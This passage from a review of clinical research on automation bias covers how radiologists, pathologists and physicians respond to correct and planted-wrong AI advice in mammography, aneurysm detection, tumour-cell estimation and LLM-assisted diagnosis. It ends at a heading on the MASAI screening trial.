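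Inattention cannot explain every case. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents rated breast images on BI-RADS, the standard set of categories for how suspicious a finding looks, and separately chose what to do for the patient. Wrong AI estimates clearly worsened the choices about patients, while the fall in BI-RADS accuracy was not statistically significant. Residents changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate in 19.4% of the cases they had categorized correctly, even though they had evidently looked at the image and understood it.

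In another mammography study, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents gave reasons for revising a rating after seeing the AI's output. When they changed the category, the reasons were split fairly evenly between having overlooked something the AI pointed out, trusting the AI more than their first judgement, and unclear reasons. When they changed only how confident they were, trust was the main reason. People are not always good at explaining their own decisions, but the answers suggest that overlooked findings and trust in the AI both play a part. The difference matters because a reminder to search the whole image would not help a resident who has already found the lesion and then defers to the software.

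### Evidence from before modern AI

The clinical research began with older, simpler software. In a 2004 study by Alberdi and colleagues, 20 professional readers judged 60 sets of mammograms with marks from a computer-aided detection program, and 19 other readers judged the same cases without it. The readers with the program found fewer cancers, and the gap was widest for cancers the program failed to mark. The researchers deliberately included many cancers that the program missed, and the two groups may have differed in skill.

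In 2012 Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed 74 studies of automation bias from healthcare and other fields. They pooled a few of the clinical studies and estimated that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by about a quarter. In 2017 Lyell and colleagues tested prescribing alerts with 120 senior medical students, who wrote prescriptions for fictional patients. Correct alerts helped the students avoid errors. But when the system failed to warn about an error, they missed it more often than they did without alerts, and more than half acted on false alerts. Students have little experience of prescribing, so practising doctors might have resisted more of the wrong advice.

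### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In the best-known recent experiment on commission errors, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists were told was an AI system. Sánchez points out that the system was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from AI. The suggestions were right for all of the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

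| Readers' experience | Correct ratings with right suggestions | Correct ratings with wrong suggestions | Bias score when the suggestion was too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 4.0 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 2.4 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 1.2 |

On average, the inexperienced readers correctly rated two or three of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, and the very experienced readers five or six. In a press release from RSNA, the North American radiology society, Dratsch called it surprising that even highly experienced radiologists were affected.

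The size of the drop is hard to interpret because Dratsch and colleagues compared wrong suggestions with right ones instead of with unaided reading. Some of the drop must come from right suggestions helping readers. Choosing the exact category is also a stricter test than deciding whether to recall a woman, since two neighbouring categories can lead to the same decision.

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were right, but differed when they were wrong. The experienced radiologists could probably see from the image when a suggestion was wrong. If experience had simply made them suspicious of software, they should have rejected more of the right suggestions too. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* reported that inexperienced readers were also less confident in their own ratings. That would make deferring to the system more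 tempting.

A later experiment altered the output of a real system. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan led a study in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category, which made them wrong but still plausible. When the wrong recommendation appeared before the radiologist had decided, she followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). The rate was 41.7% for the least experienced readers and 30.0% for the most experienced, although each of these groups had only two people. (The study also tested anchoring, by showing the advice after a first reading, and whether heat maps explaining the AI's output would help.)

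### Cancers that the software misses

Omission errors are harder to study, because researchers need cancers that the software has missed but a person can see. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, found such cases in the output of Lunit, a commercial program. Ten readers from the English breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI, then again six weeks later with the program's prompts. The set contained 40 cancers, 14 of which the program had missed, and 20 mammograms without cancer, 14 of which it had wrongly flagged.

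For the 14 cancers that the program missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI (about ten cancers) and 39% with it (five or six). The readers were experienced, and the task was familiar to them.

On the mammograms that the program wrongly flagged, the readers' specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it, so they cleared more healthy women when they saw the false flags. A simple theory of automation bias would predict the opposite. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one such mammogram. Six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area on it when reading alone, but only two did with AI, even though the program displayed three prompts.

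The scores shown with the prompts are one possible explanation. The program displayed any region that scored at least 10 out of 100, and the highest score on that mammogram was 35. A reader who was worried about an area may have taken a low score as reassurance. Another possible explanation is that the readers became less willing to recall women in the second round, which would lower sensitivity on the missed cancers and raise specificity on the healthy women. Everyone read without AI first and with AI second, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the AI from the effect of order.

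The eye-tracking results make it less likely that a general change between rounds is the whole explanation, because the readers' gaze did not change when the program was right. Cameras recorded fixations, the moments when a reader's gaze rests on one spot. For cancers that the program had missed, fixations fell from 0.47 to 0.44 per second with AI. For false flags, the average fixation shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. (AuntMinnie reports the shorter fixations for the missed cancers, but the researchers' abstract reports them for the false flags.) In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), Taib and colleagues interpret these changes as reduced search effort where the AI had failed to highlight the right area.

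That interpretation fits the attention account, but the changes in gaze were small. Fixations became about 6% less frequent, while the readers lost almost half of the detections they had made alone. Perhaps they skipped the area containing the cancer, which an average over the whole reading would barely show. Or they may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the program had not marked it, which would support the trust account.

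Other eye-tracking studies show that the same shift in attention can help. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and became more accurate. Hall (2025), in *Mammography Study*, reports that the twelve radiologists read 150 mammograms and that the area under the curve rose by 4% with AI, with no difference in sensitivity, specificity or reading time. Looking less at unmarked tissue is efficient when the software has marked the cancer, but radiologists may miss a cancer that it has not marked.

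Software does not always shorten the search. In the chest X-ray pilot study *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, radiologists took longer and looked at the lesions for longer when the software's boxes were on the image. Taib and colleagues' readers took a median of 25 seconds on mammograms with no prompts and 34 seconds on those with four or more.

From these results, Taib and colleagues suggest that because readers may dismiss false positives, developers should concentrate on reducing false negatives without adding prompts. For a given program, these aims conflict, because lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but adds prompts. The suggestion also depends on readers recognising false positives, which less experienced readers may not be able to do.

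### Brain aneurysms: novices and specialists

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, tested how false flags affect radiologists looking for brain aneurysms, which are bulges in arteries that may burst. Nine radiologists read 20 scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial AI program called mdbrain and once without it. Ten of the scans had at least one false flag. Unlike in Taib and colleagues' study, each reader used AI for some scans in the first session and for the others in the second, so practice could not favour one condition. The researchers first showed the readers five correct examples to build trust, and told them to look at the AI's marks before the original images.

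Each group had three readers, who together made 30 ratings of the places that the program had wrongly flagged.

| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated "certainly no aneurysm" without AI | 19 of 30 | 18 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Rated "certainly no aneurysm" with AI | 7 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Follow-up MRI scans recommended without AI | 9 | 7 | 8 |
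| Follow-up MRI scans recommended with AI | 21 | 9 | 6 |
| Sensitivity for aneurysms without AI | 69% | 97% | 94% |
| Sensitivity for aneurysms with AI | 100% | 97% | 97% |

The benefits and harms of AI were both largest among the inexperienced readers, who were residents with no more than a year in neuroradiology. With AI, they found about 11 more aneurysms in total and recommended 12 more unnecessary MRI scans. For the other two groups, none of the changes in response to false flags was statistically significant.

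The nearly one-to-one ratio of unnecessary scans to extra aneurysms found comes from an experiment in which half of the patients had an aneurysm, compared with about 2% of the general population. Kim and colleagues cite a pooled sensitivity of 91.2% and specificity of 83.5% for such programs, which would produce about 180 correct flags and 1,620 false ones per 10,000 people in the general population. (They say one in nine flags would be correct, but that is the ratio of correct to false flags. The PPV is one in ten.) If residents responded to the false flags as they did in the experiment, they would recommend roughly ten unnecessary scans for every extra aneurysm found.

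The specialists' performance may have held steady because the program's false flags were on normal features of the blood vessels, such as a loop or the funnel-shaped start of a small branch. A flag marks exactly where to look, and a specialist can recognise the feature there. A missed lesion has no such marker, which may be why Taib and colleagues' experienced readers coped well with false flags and badly with missed cancers. Kim and colleagues did not test cases in which the program missed an aneurysm. Many of their readers assumed that its makers had tuned it for high sensitivity, and they showed little concern about what it might miss. All three groups also read faster with AI, by about a quarter overall.

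### Faulty advice from a language model

In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial to measure automation bias in doctors who diagnose written cases with help from ChatGPT. The trial took place in Pakistan between June and August 2025 with 44 physicians. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes for six cases and could choose whether to read ChatGPT's recommendations. One group received unaltered recommendations, while the other received recommendations with errors that the researchers had inserted in three cases.

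The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9% in the group given unaltered recommendations and 73.3% in the group given a partly faulty set. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the unaltered group and 76.1% in the partly faulty group.

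These averages understate the effect of a faulty recommendation, because half of the second group's cases had unaltered advice. If the second group did as well on those cases as the first group, and the cases were equally difficult, it averaged about 62% on the faulty half. That figure still includes physicians who ignored the advice, as NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

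In the trial, these physicians did not reliably catch the errors, even after training. Because all of them had taken the training, the trial cannot show whether it helped. There was also no group working without ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether physicians with partly faulty advice did worse than they would have alone.

Sánchez hypothesizes that checking a language model's answer is harder than checking a flag on a scan, because a radiologist can look at the flagged spot, while a doctor verifying a diagnosis has to redo much of the reasoning. He also thinks it plausible that fluent, assured language makes an answer seem more reliable than it is, but he found no study that had tested this directly.

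People also defer to wrong advice from other people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell to a similar extent. Some automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to advice. But *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found a difference when radiologists read mammograms after a first reader. The AI and human first readers had almost the same sensitivity (83.6% and 84.3%), but the final sensitivity was 85.2% when the AI had read first and 90.7% when a person had. The second readers may have relied more on the AI, or they may have been better at finding the cancers that other people had missed.

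### How often can the software be wrong?

Software that sometimes misleads doctors can still help them overall. Let U be a doctor's accuracy without advice, R her accuracy when the advice is right and W her accuracy when it is wrong. If the advice is wrong in a share e of cases, her overall accuracy with the software is:

(1 − e) × R + e × W

The software breaks even when this equals U. Solving for e gives the break-even error rate:

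e* = (R − U) ÷ (R − W)

For the doctor who scores 90% with right advice, 80% alone and 45% with wrong advice, e* is 10 ÷ 45, or 22%. Her accuracy rises from 80% to about 88% if the software is wrong in 5% of cases, but falls to 76.5% if it is wrong in 30%.

The formula has the same structure as the one for the referral threshold p*. Right advice brings a gain of ten points and wrong advice a loss of 35, and e* is the gain divided by the sum of the two. Strong automation bias therefore does not by itself make software harmful, and software that rarely adds anything can do harm even when the bias is weak. Specialists lose less from wrong advice but also gain less from right advice. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, R − W, which equals the gain plus the loss, was 59.9 points for the inexperienced readers and 36.8 for the very experienced. If right advice improved on unaided reading by ten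 points for the inexperienced readers but only three for the very experienced, e* would be 17% and 8% respectively. The very experienced readers would then need more accurate software, even though they resisted wrong advice better.

The simple formula assumes that a doctor working alone would do equally well on the cases the software gets right and the cases it gets wrong. In practice, the cases the software gets wrong may also be harder for the doctor. If she would score only 60% alone on those cases, wrong advice lowers her score by 15 points instead of 35, and with the same ten-point gain, e* rises to 40%. If she would score 95% alone on them, wrong advice lowers her score by 50 points and e* falls to 17%. Experiments that plant errors at random cannot show which situation is more realistic, because the software's real mistakes are not random.

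In screening, a single error rate also hides missed disease. In the Swedish mammography example, the program that never flags anyone has an error rate of only 0.8%, far below 22%, so the calculation has to be done separately for people with the disease. Among the cancers that Taib and colleagues' program missed, AI lowered the readers' sensitivity by 32 percentage points. At that loss, a program that misses 20% of cancers must raise readers' sensitivity for the other 80% by eight points to keep overall sensitivity unchanged. A program that misses 5% needs a gain of less than two points.

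### Do the results carry over to practice?

The usual objection to these experiments is that the advice was wrong far too often.

| Study | Cases with wrong advice | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bernstein and colleagues | 12 of 90 | 13% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 (after 10 with right advice) | 30% |
| Pesapane's study, from AuntMinnieEurope | 60 of 200 | 30% |
| Taib and colleagues | 28 of 60 | 47% |
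| Kim and colleagues | 10 of 20 | 50% |
| Qazi and colleagues | 3 of 6 | 50% |

No hospital would keep a mammography program that was wrong about half of its patients, so these studies cannot show how many errors automation bias causes in practice, as Pesapane's team and Sánchez both point out. But the high error rate could also make the studies understate how strongly each piece of wrong advice affects a doctor. A radiologist who notices several mistakes in an afternoon will probably become more careful, while one whose program has been right for months has little reason to. In an editorial quoted by Hall, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced colleagues who are used to a program working well might overlook a change in its performance after an update. W, the accuracy with wrong advice, could therefore be lower for good software than for bad, which would also lower e*.

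The stakes were also unrealistic, since no patient would be harmed if a reader accepted a wrong suggestion. Real consequences might make doctors check more carefully. But Kim and colleagues note that their readers knew they were looking for aneurysms and probably searched more thoroughly than they would on a normal working day. Two of the radiologists also said that in practice they would feel compelled to follow up the AI's flags for legal reasons, even if they doubted there was an aneurysm. Real stakes could therefore reduce omission errors while making needless follow-up more common.

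A third objection is that experts doing their usual work may show little bias. The aneurysm study supports this, but it had only three very experienced readers and 30 ratings, and it tested only false flags. The total of "certainly no aneurysm" ratings stayed at 19, though a few ratings could have changed in each direction. Taib and colleagues' readers were also experienced and doing their usual task, yet they missed many more cancers when the program flagged nothing. They had little experience of working with AI, however, and might have learned its weaknesses with time. The test used one company's program and only ten readers, so the 32-point loss is a rough estimate even for cases like these. Experience seems to protect doctors better against false flags than against the program's misses, but nobody has tested both in a large group of specialists over months of ordinary work.

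### Under-reliance

The opposite error is under-reliance, in which a doctor rejects or ignores correct advice. The general practitioners who rejected correct eye referrals made this error. So did the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study, who chose a different category about a fifth of the time when the suggested one was right.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest sign of under-reliance on language models. The study randomised 50 American physicians to work through difficult written cases with either their usual reference sources or those sources plus GPT-4. According to Sánchez, the median score was 74% without the model and 76% with it, and the adjusted difference of two points could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians got little or no benefit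 from access to a model that did much better than they did.

The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. But they may also have asked the model poor questions and received worse answers than the researchers did, which would not be under-reliance. Goh and colleagues did not test either explanation. The study used GPT-4, which is now old, and later models or more practised users could give a different result.

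An experiment that measures only automation bias can rank a less accurate doctor above a more accurate one. Suppose a program is right in 95 of 100 cases, two doctors working alone would each be right in 80, and the program's mistakes are unrelated to theirs. A doctor who always follows the program makes five errors, all by following wrong advice, and would show the strongest possible bias in an experiment with planted errors. A doctor who always ignores it shows no bias but makes 20 errors, 19 of them in cases the program got right.

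## Confirmation bias and anchoring on the AI's answer

A doctor who gives the same wrong answer as the software may have deferred to it. She may also have been wrong already, in which case the match only made her more confident, or she may have seen the software's answer first and adjusted it too little. Dratsch and colleagues measured how often radiologists were right when the advice was wrong, which cannot distinguish between these explanations.

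### Three routes to one wrong answer

Suppose a pathologist has to estimate the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample. The true share is 20%, but an AI program estimates 40%. Laboratories need this estimate because genetic tests require a minimum share of tumour cells, 25% for direct DNA sequencing. If the pathologist's estimate is too high, the laboratory may run a test that misses a mutation.

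If a clinician sees the program's estimate of 40% before she examines the sample, she may start from that number, decide it is a little high and settle on 35%. This is anchoring, which differs from abandoning a correct estimate because she had not yet formed one of her own.

Automation bias is clearest when she examines the sample first and correctly writes down 20%, then changes her estimate to 35% after the program shows 40%.

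If her first estimate had been 35%, the program's 40% would seem to support it. She would then keep her answer, feel surer of it and be less likely to count the cells or ask a colleague. This is confirmation bias, and researchers call the misleading support "false confirmation".

Her report gives 35% in all three cases. Which of them can occur depends on whether she reads before seeing the program's number, because a doctor can only abandon or confirm a view she already holds. If she reads first, she can't anchor on the program's number, but she may anchor on her own. If she had started at 35% and the program had correctly shown 20%, she might have moved only to 30%.

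Researchers do not use these terms consistently. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates anchoring with a radiologist who worries about a lesion, drops her concern when the AI gives it a low score, and misses a cancer. In this report, that error counts as giving up a correct view.

### Pathologists with an AI estimate on the screen

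In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 people, 25 of them pathologists, on this kind of estimate. More than half of the 28 had over 15 years' experience. The participants estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images without AI, then did so again two weeks later for the same images with a real program's prediction on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown. The program was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others.

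The program reduced the mean error from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

To measure automation bias, the researchers checked whether each estimate was on the correct side of the 25% limit for DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, the participant switched sides to agree with the program. Of these switches, 29 corrected a wrong answer and 38 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Switching therefore introduced slightly more wrong answers than it corrected, even though the average error of the estimates fell.

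The researchers report an automation bias rate of 7%, which is the 38 harmful switches divided by all 560 estimates. But this error was impossible in many of those estimates, because the program was right or the participant was already wrong. The rate among the rest must be higher. On the other hand, some of the 38 switches were probably ordinary inconsistency between a participant's two readings.

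To measure anchoring, Rosbach and colleagues modelled each final estimate as a weighted combination of the participant's earlier estimate, with a weight of 0.55, and the program's prediction, with a weight of 0.44. The program's weight, which they call a moderate anchoring effect, is not obviously too high. Averaging two independent estimates of similar quality usually reduces the error, and the researchers cite a weight of about 50% as a rational use of good advice. People usually move only about 30% of the way towards advice.

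Participants also moved towards the program's prediction when it was worse than their own estimate, though by less. This made their estimates less accurate, but they had no sure way to know which predictions were bad. More experienced participants relied on the program less. Demonstrating anchoring in the strict sense would require showing that pathologists give the same number more weight when they see it before forming their own estimate than when they see it afterwards. This experiment could not test that because the prediction always appeared with the image.

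### The effect of time pressure

Harmful switches were equally frequent with and without the countdown, at 19 in 280 estimates each. The average error in those cases was larger with the countdown (27.8 points, compared with 19.4), but the cases were so few and the errors varied so widely that this difference could easily be due to chance.

The evidence is better that participants relied on the program more when they were hurried. The weight of its prediction rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and a separate measure of reliance also rose by a statistically significant amount. Some of this extra reliance was probably sensible, because the countdown made participants' unaided estimates worse and so made the program's help more valuable. A timer on each image also imitates a pathologist's working day imperfectly, since the pressure there comes from the number of samples waiting.

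### When the program shares the expert's mistake

The same group had already looked for false confirmation in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024). That paper describes the same design and an identical breakdown of participants by age, sex and experience, so the two papers appear to analyse one experiment and should not count as independent evidence.

This analysis covers only final estimates that were wrong by more than five percentage points. In one set of cases, the participant's first estimate and the program's prediction were within 15 points of each other and wrong in the same direction. In the other set, the two numbers were further apart.

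| | Close, and wrong in the same direction (78 estimates) | Further apart (139 estimates) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the program's prediction | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Weight of the participant's first estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.24 |

Participants gave the program's answer more weight when it matched their own mistake, and were more confident in the resulting wrong answer. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that the AI triggered confirmation bias.

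The results fit that conclusion, but they have other explanations. If a prediction is very far from an expert's own estimate, the program may well have malfunctioned, so the expert can reasonably give the prediction less weight. When the two estimates are almost the same, it is hard to tell statistically which one the final answer followed. The confidence gap may come partly from the images, since a clear image could make people more confident and bring their estimates closer to the program's.

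Such differences between images matter less in a study where radiology residents rated the same mammograms before and after seeing the AI's output. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* suggests that some residents who changed only their confidence were reassured by the AI without re-examining the image.

The 2024 paper also reports that time pressure weakened confirmation bias, but its figures do not establish this. They show how much of the gap between a participant's first estimate and the program's prediction remained in the final answer, which was 65% without the countdown and 56% with it. Greater reliance on the program would produce the same drop even if confirmation bias had not changed, because participants who move further towards the prediction leave less of the gap. The researchers did not repeat the comparison in the table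 separately for hurried and unhurried estimates, so the effect of time pressure on false confirmation is still unknown.

They also cite a study by Rosenbacke in which doctors assessed the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost none of them revised a wrong decision when the AI confirmed it, and such cases made up two-thirds of all errors. Most of those doctors would presumably have made the same mistake without AI, but they lost a chance to correct it when the AI agreed with them.

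### Seeing the advice before or after a first reading

In the mammography experiment led by Filippo Pesapane, six radiologists made 360 readings with recommendations that the researchers had shifted by one category. The recommendation appeared before the radiologist had decided in half of these readings, and after a first reading in the other half. The counts below are calculated from the percentages that AuntMinnieEurope reports.

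| Experience (two radiologists in each group) | Followed wrong advice shown first | Changed a correct first reading to match wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 25 of 60 | 23 of 60 |
| Medium | 22 of 60 | 21 of 60 |
| High | 18 of 60 | 17 of 60 |
| All | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 61 of 180 (33.9%) |

Pesapane's team calls the errors in the last column anchoring, but Rosbach and colleagues would count them as automation bias. Rosbach's rate of 7% does not contradict the 33.9% here, because Pesapane's team counted only readings in which the advice was wrong.

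The last column is also stronger evidence that the AI changed someone's mind, because the radiologist had just made a correct reading. When the advice came first, some radiologists who "followed" it may have been about to choose the neighbouring category anyway. Because the two rates measure different things, their similarity does not show that order is unimportant. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes research in which physicians deferred more to a language model when they saw its answer first. Reading first is often proposed as a remedy, but the 61 changed readings show that radiologists can still abandon a correct reading after seeing the AI's answer.

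The rates are rough because there were only six readers. Only seven readings separate the least and most experienced groups in the first column, and one unusually cautious radiologist could account for that difference. Readings by the same person also tend to resemble each other, so 180 readings by six people are weaker evidence about radiologists in general than 180 readings by 180 people would be. All six read images from a single centre, and half of the examinations showed cancer. The experiment is good evidence that specialists sometimes abandon a correct reading for plausible wrong advice, but it doesn't reliably show how often they do.

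In a session that always came last, the radiologists also saw heat maps of the areas that had influenced the AI. The two rates fell to 17.8% and 17.2%, but the radiologists had already read the same mammograms twice and may have learned to be more suspicious of the advice. After statistical adjustment, the odds of following advice shown first were 44% lower with heat maps, compared with 62% lower based on the raw counts.

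### Why feedback did not correct the doctors

Readers in these experiments got no feedback on whether they were right. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave doctors immediate feedback on every decision. They recruited participants through Prolific, an online survey platform, and analysed data from 223 self-described physicians, 105 in the first experiment and 118 in the second.

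Each participant saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The doctor decided whether to treat each patient and then learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it.

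At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second. The patient counts below are what a doctor with average treatment rates could expect to see.

| Experiment and AI label | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without the drug | Average rating | Correct rating |
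|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, high sensitivity | 19 of 27 | 1 of 3 | 69.5 | 50 |
| First, low sensitivity | 12 of 17 | 3 of 13 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Second, high sensitivity | 16 of 23 | 5 of 7 | 67.6 | 0 |
| Second, low sensitivity | 8 of 11 | 13 of 19 | 47.2 | 0 |

The feedback failed partly because the label influenced who got the drug. In the first experiment, the doctors treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. They then saw about five more recoveries in the highly sensitive group, as the label had led them to expect, but only because they had treated more of those patients. A doctor had to compare the treated patients in the two groups to discover that the label was meaningless.

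Even that comparison would have been inconclusive for a single doctor, because with 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, the margin of error on the difference is about 28 percentage points. A doctor who began with some trust in the AI could reasonably have kept some of it. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the system may have been sensible, since the doctors knew nothing else about the disease or the drug.

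The doctors' overestimate is harder to excuse in the second experiment, where 70% of patients recovered without treatment. No drug could have raised recovery by more than 30 percentage points, yet the doctors rated this useless one 67.6 for highly sensitive patients. They had left only about seven of those patients untreated, so they mostly saw people take the drug and get better. In both experiments, the ratings for this group were close to 70, the percentage who recovered with the drug. Perhaps the doctors reported that figure without subtracting the percentage who would have recovered anyway.

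Only the doctors in the first experiment rated the reliability of the AI classification. Their average rating was 3.65 out of 5, between "neutral" and "somewhat reliable". These ratings had no detectable relation to how the doctors treated patients.

The task was much simpler than medical practice. The doctors had no patient histories or test results, could only treat or not treat, and did not know whether anyone had validated the AI. Nobody checked their medical licences. No comparison group saw labels from another source, so the experiments cannot show that the AI had any special influence. In an earlier study by the same researchers, members of the public made the same mistakes with a classification that was not presented as AI, so the results may be due more to the presence of a label than to its coming from an AI.

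A clinic that sends only flagged patients for further tests has a similar problem with feedback, because it learns little about the others.

### Why agreement can be weak evidence

When a doctor and a program agree on an answer, the doctor's opinion adds more support if the doctor reached that answer independently.

If both answers to a yes-or-no question are equally likely beforehand and each reader is right 90% of the time, the odds that one reader's answer is right are 9 to 1. If a second reader, whose errors are independent of the first's, gives the same answer without seeing the first reader's, the odds rise to 81 to 1, so about 1% of agreed answers are wrong.

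If the second reader sees the first answer and simply adopts it half of the time, she will agree in 95% of cases when the first reader is right and in 55% when the first reader is wrong. Her agreement raises the odds that the answer is right only to about 15.5 to 1 (9 × 95 ÷ 55), and about 6% of agreed answers are wrong. If she always adopts the first answer, 10% are wrong, the same as with one reader. Her disagreement is still informative, because in this example she disagrees only when she has judged the case herself.

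Confirmation bias also weakens independence. A doctor who records her own view first and then accepts the program's answer only when it matches hers will miss many useful corrections. Two readers who never see each other's answers are still not completely independent, because the same difficult image can mislead both.

Human readers can lose their independence too. Conti and colleagues note that the comparison group in the Swedish MASAI trial had unblinded double reading, so the second radiologist could see the first one's assessment. *Biasing Influence of 'Mental Shortcuts' on Diagnostic Decision-Making* (Branch, Santana and Hegdé, 2022) found that radiologists can overlook breast cancer when they have information from an earlier diagnosis. A single AI program, however, may read for every radiologist in a hospital, so the same weakness can mislead all of them.

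The barcode scan that reassured the nurse at UCSF was not an independent check on the dose. Similarly, high agreement between radiologists and their software is poor evidence that either is accurate, unless the radiologists recorded their own readings before seeing the software's.

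## Breast cancer screening: from reader experiments to trials

When a radiologist and software both miss a cancer on a mammogram, it is usually found within a few years, either between screenings as an interval cancer or at the next screening. Breast screening programmes record these cancers, so researchers can check whether the errors seen in reader experiments also occur in routine screening.

### Computer-aided detection

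The US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammograms in 1998. According to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, the public insurer Medicare was paying for it by 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of mammograms.

These programs marked many spots as suspicious. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection*, a 2003 experiment, the program marked 82% of the mammograms from women without cancer. With the marks, 19 radiologists found 42.1% of the cancers that earlier screening had missed, up from 32.2% without them. But they also recalled healthy women in 23.9% of readings, up from 16.9%.

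In ordinary clinics, radiologists using computer-aided detection (CAD) recalled more women without clearly finding more cancers. The National Cancer Institute's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007) summarises a study by Joshua Fenton and colleagues of 429,345 mammograms from 43 American facilities, seven of which adopted CAD between 1998 and 2002. With CAD, radiologists recalled 32% more women, and 20% more women had a biopsy. The detection rate was almost unchanged, at 4.15 cancers per 1,000 mammograms without CAD and 4.20 with it. For every cancer the software marked, radiologists considered about 2,000 false marks. Fenton and colleagues estimated that each additional cancer found with CAD came with 156 false recalls and 14 unnecessary biopsies. That estimate is rough because fewer than 160 of the women screened with CAD had cancer, too few to rule out a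 moderate gain in sensitivity.

Later studies were larger and found less harm, but still no benefit. In a follow-up of 1.6 million mammograms, summarised in NEJM Clinician, recalls rose only from 8.4% to 8.9% at facilities that introduced CAD, and sensitivity did not change. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and Buist, 2015) compared 495,818 mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it. Sensitivity and specificity were the same, according to The ASCO Post's *Study Finds No Improvement in Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography*. Radiologists using CAD found more ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), an early cancer confined to the milk ducts that may never spread.

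The extra recalls may have faded because radiologists learned to ignore the marks. With 2,000 false marks for each true one, ignoring most of them would be reasonable. But none of these studies was randomised, and the programs and image quality also changed over the years.

### How programmes use AI now

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each screening mammogram, as Conti and colleagues note. If either finds it suspicious, a consensus meeting typically decides whether to recall the woman. Programmes have added AI to this routine in several ways, and each makes different human errors more likely.

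| Use of AI | What the radiologists get | Errors it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Low-risk mammograms go to one reader and high-risk ones to two | Searching the low-risk images too little, or recalling too readily from the high-risk ones |
| Marks on the image | Suspicious areas, often with a score | Missing an unmarked cancer, or recalling a woman because of a false mark |
| Independent second or third reader | The program's flag, at the consensus meeting | Dismissing a correct flag because no colleague saw anything |
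| Safety net | A warning after the radiologist has called a suspicious image normal | Rejecting a correct warning, or reading less carefully because the program will catch mistakes |

The large studies combine or vary these uses, so a good result for one of them does not automatically apply to the others.

### MASAI

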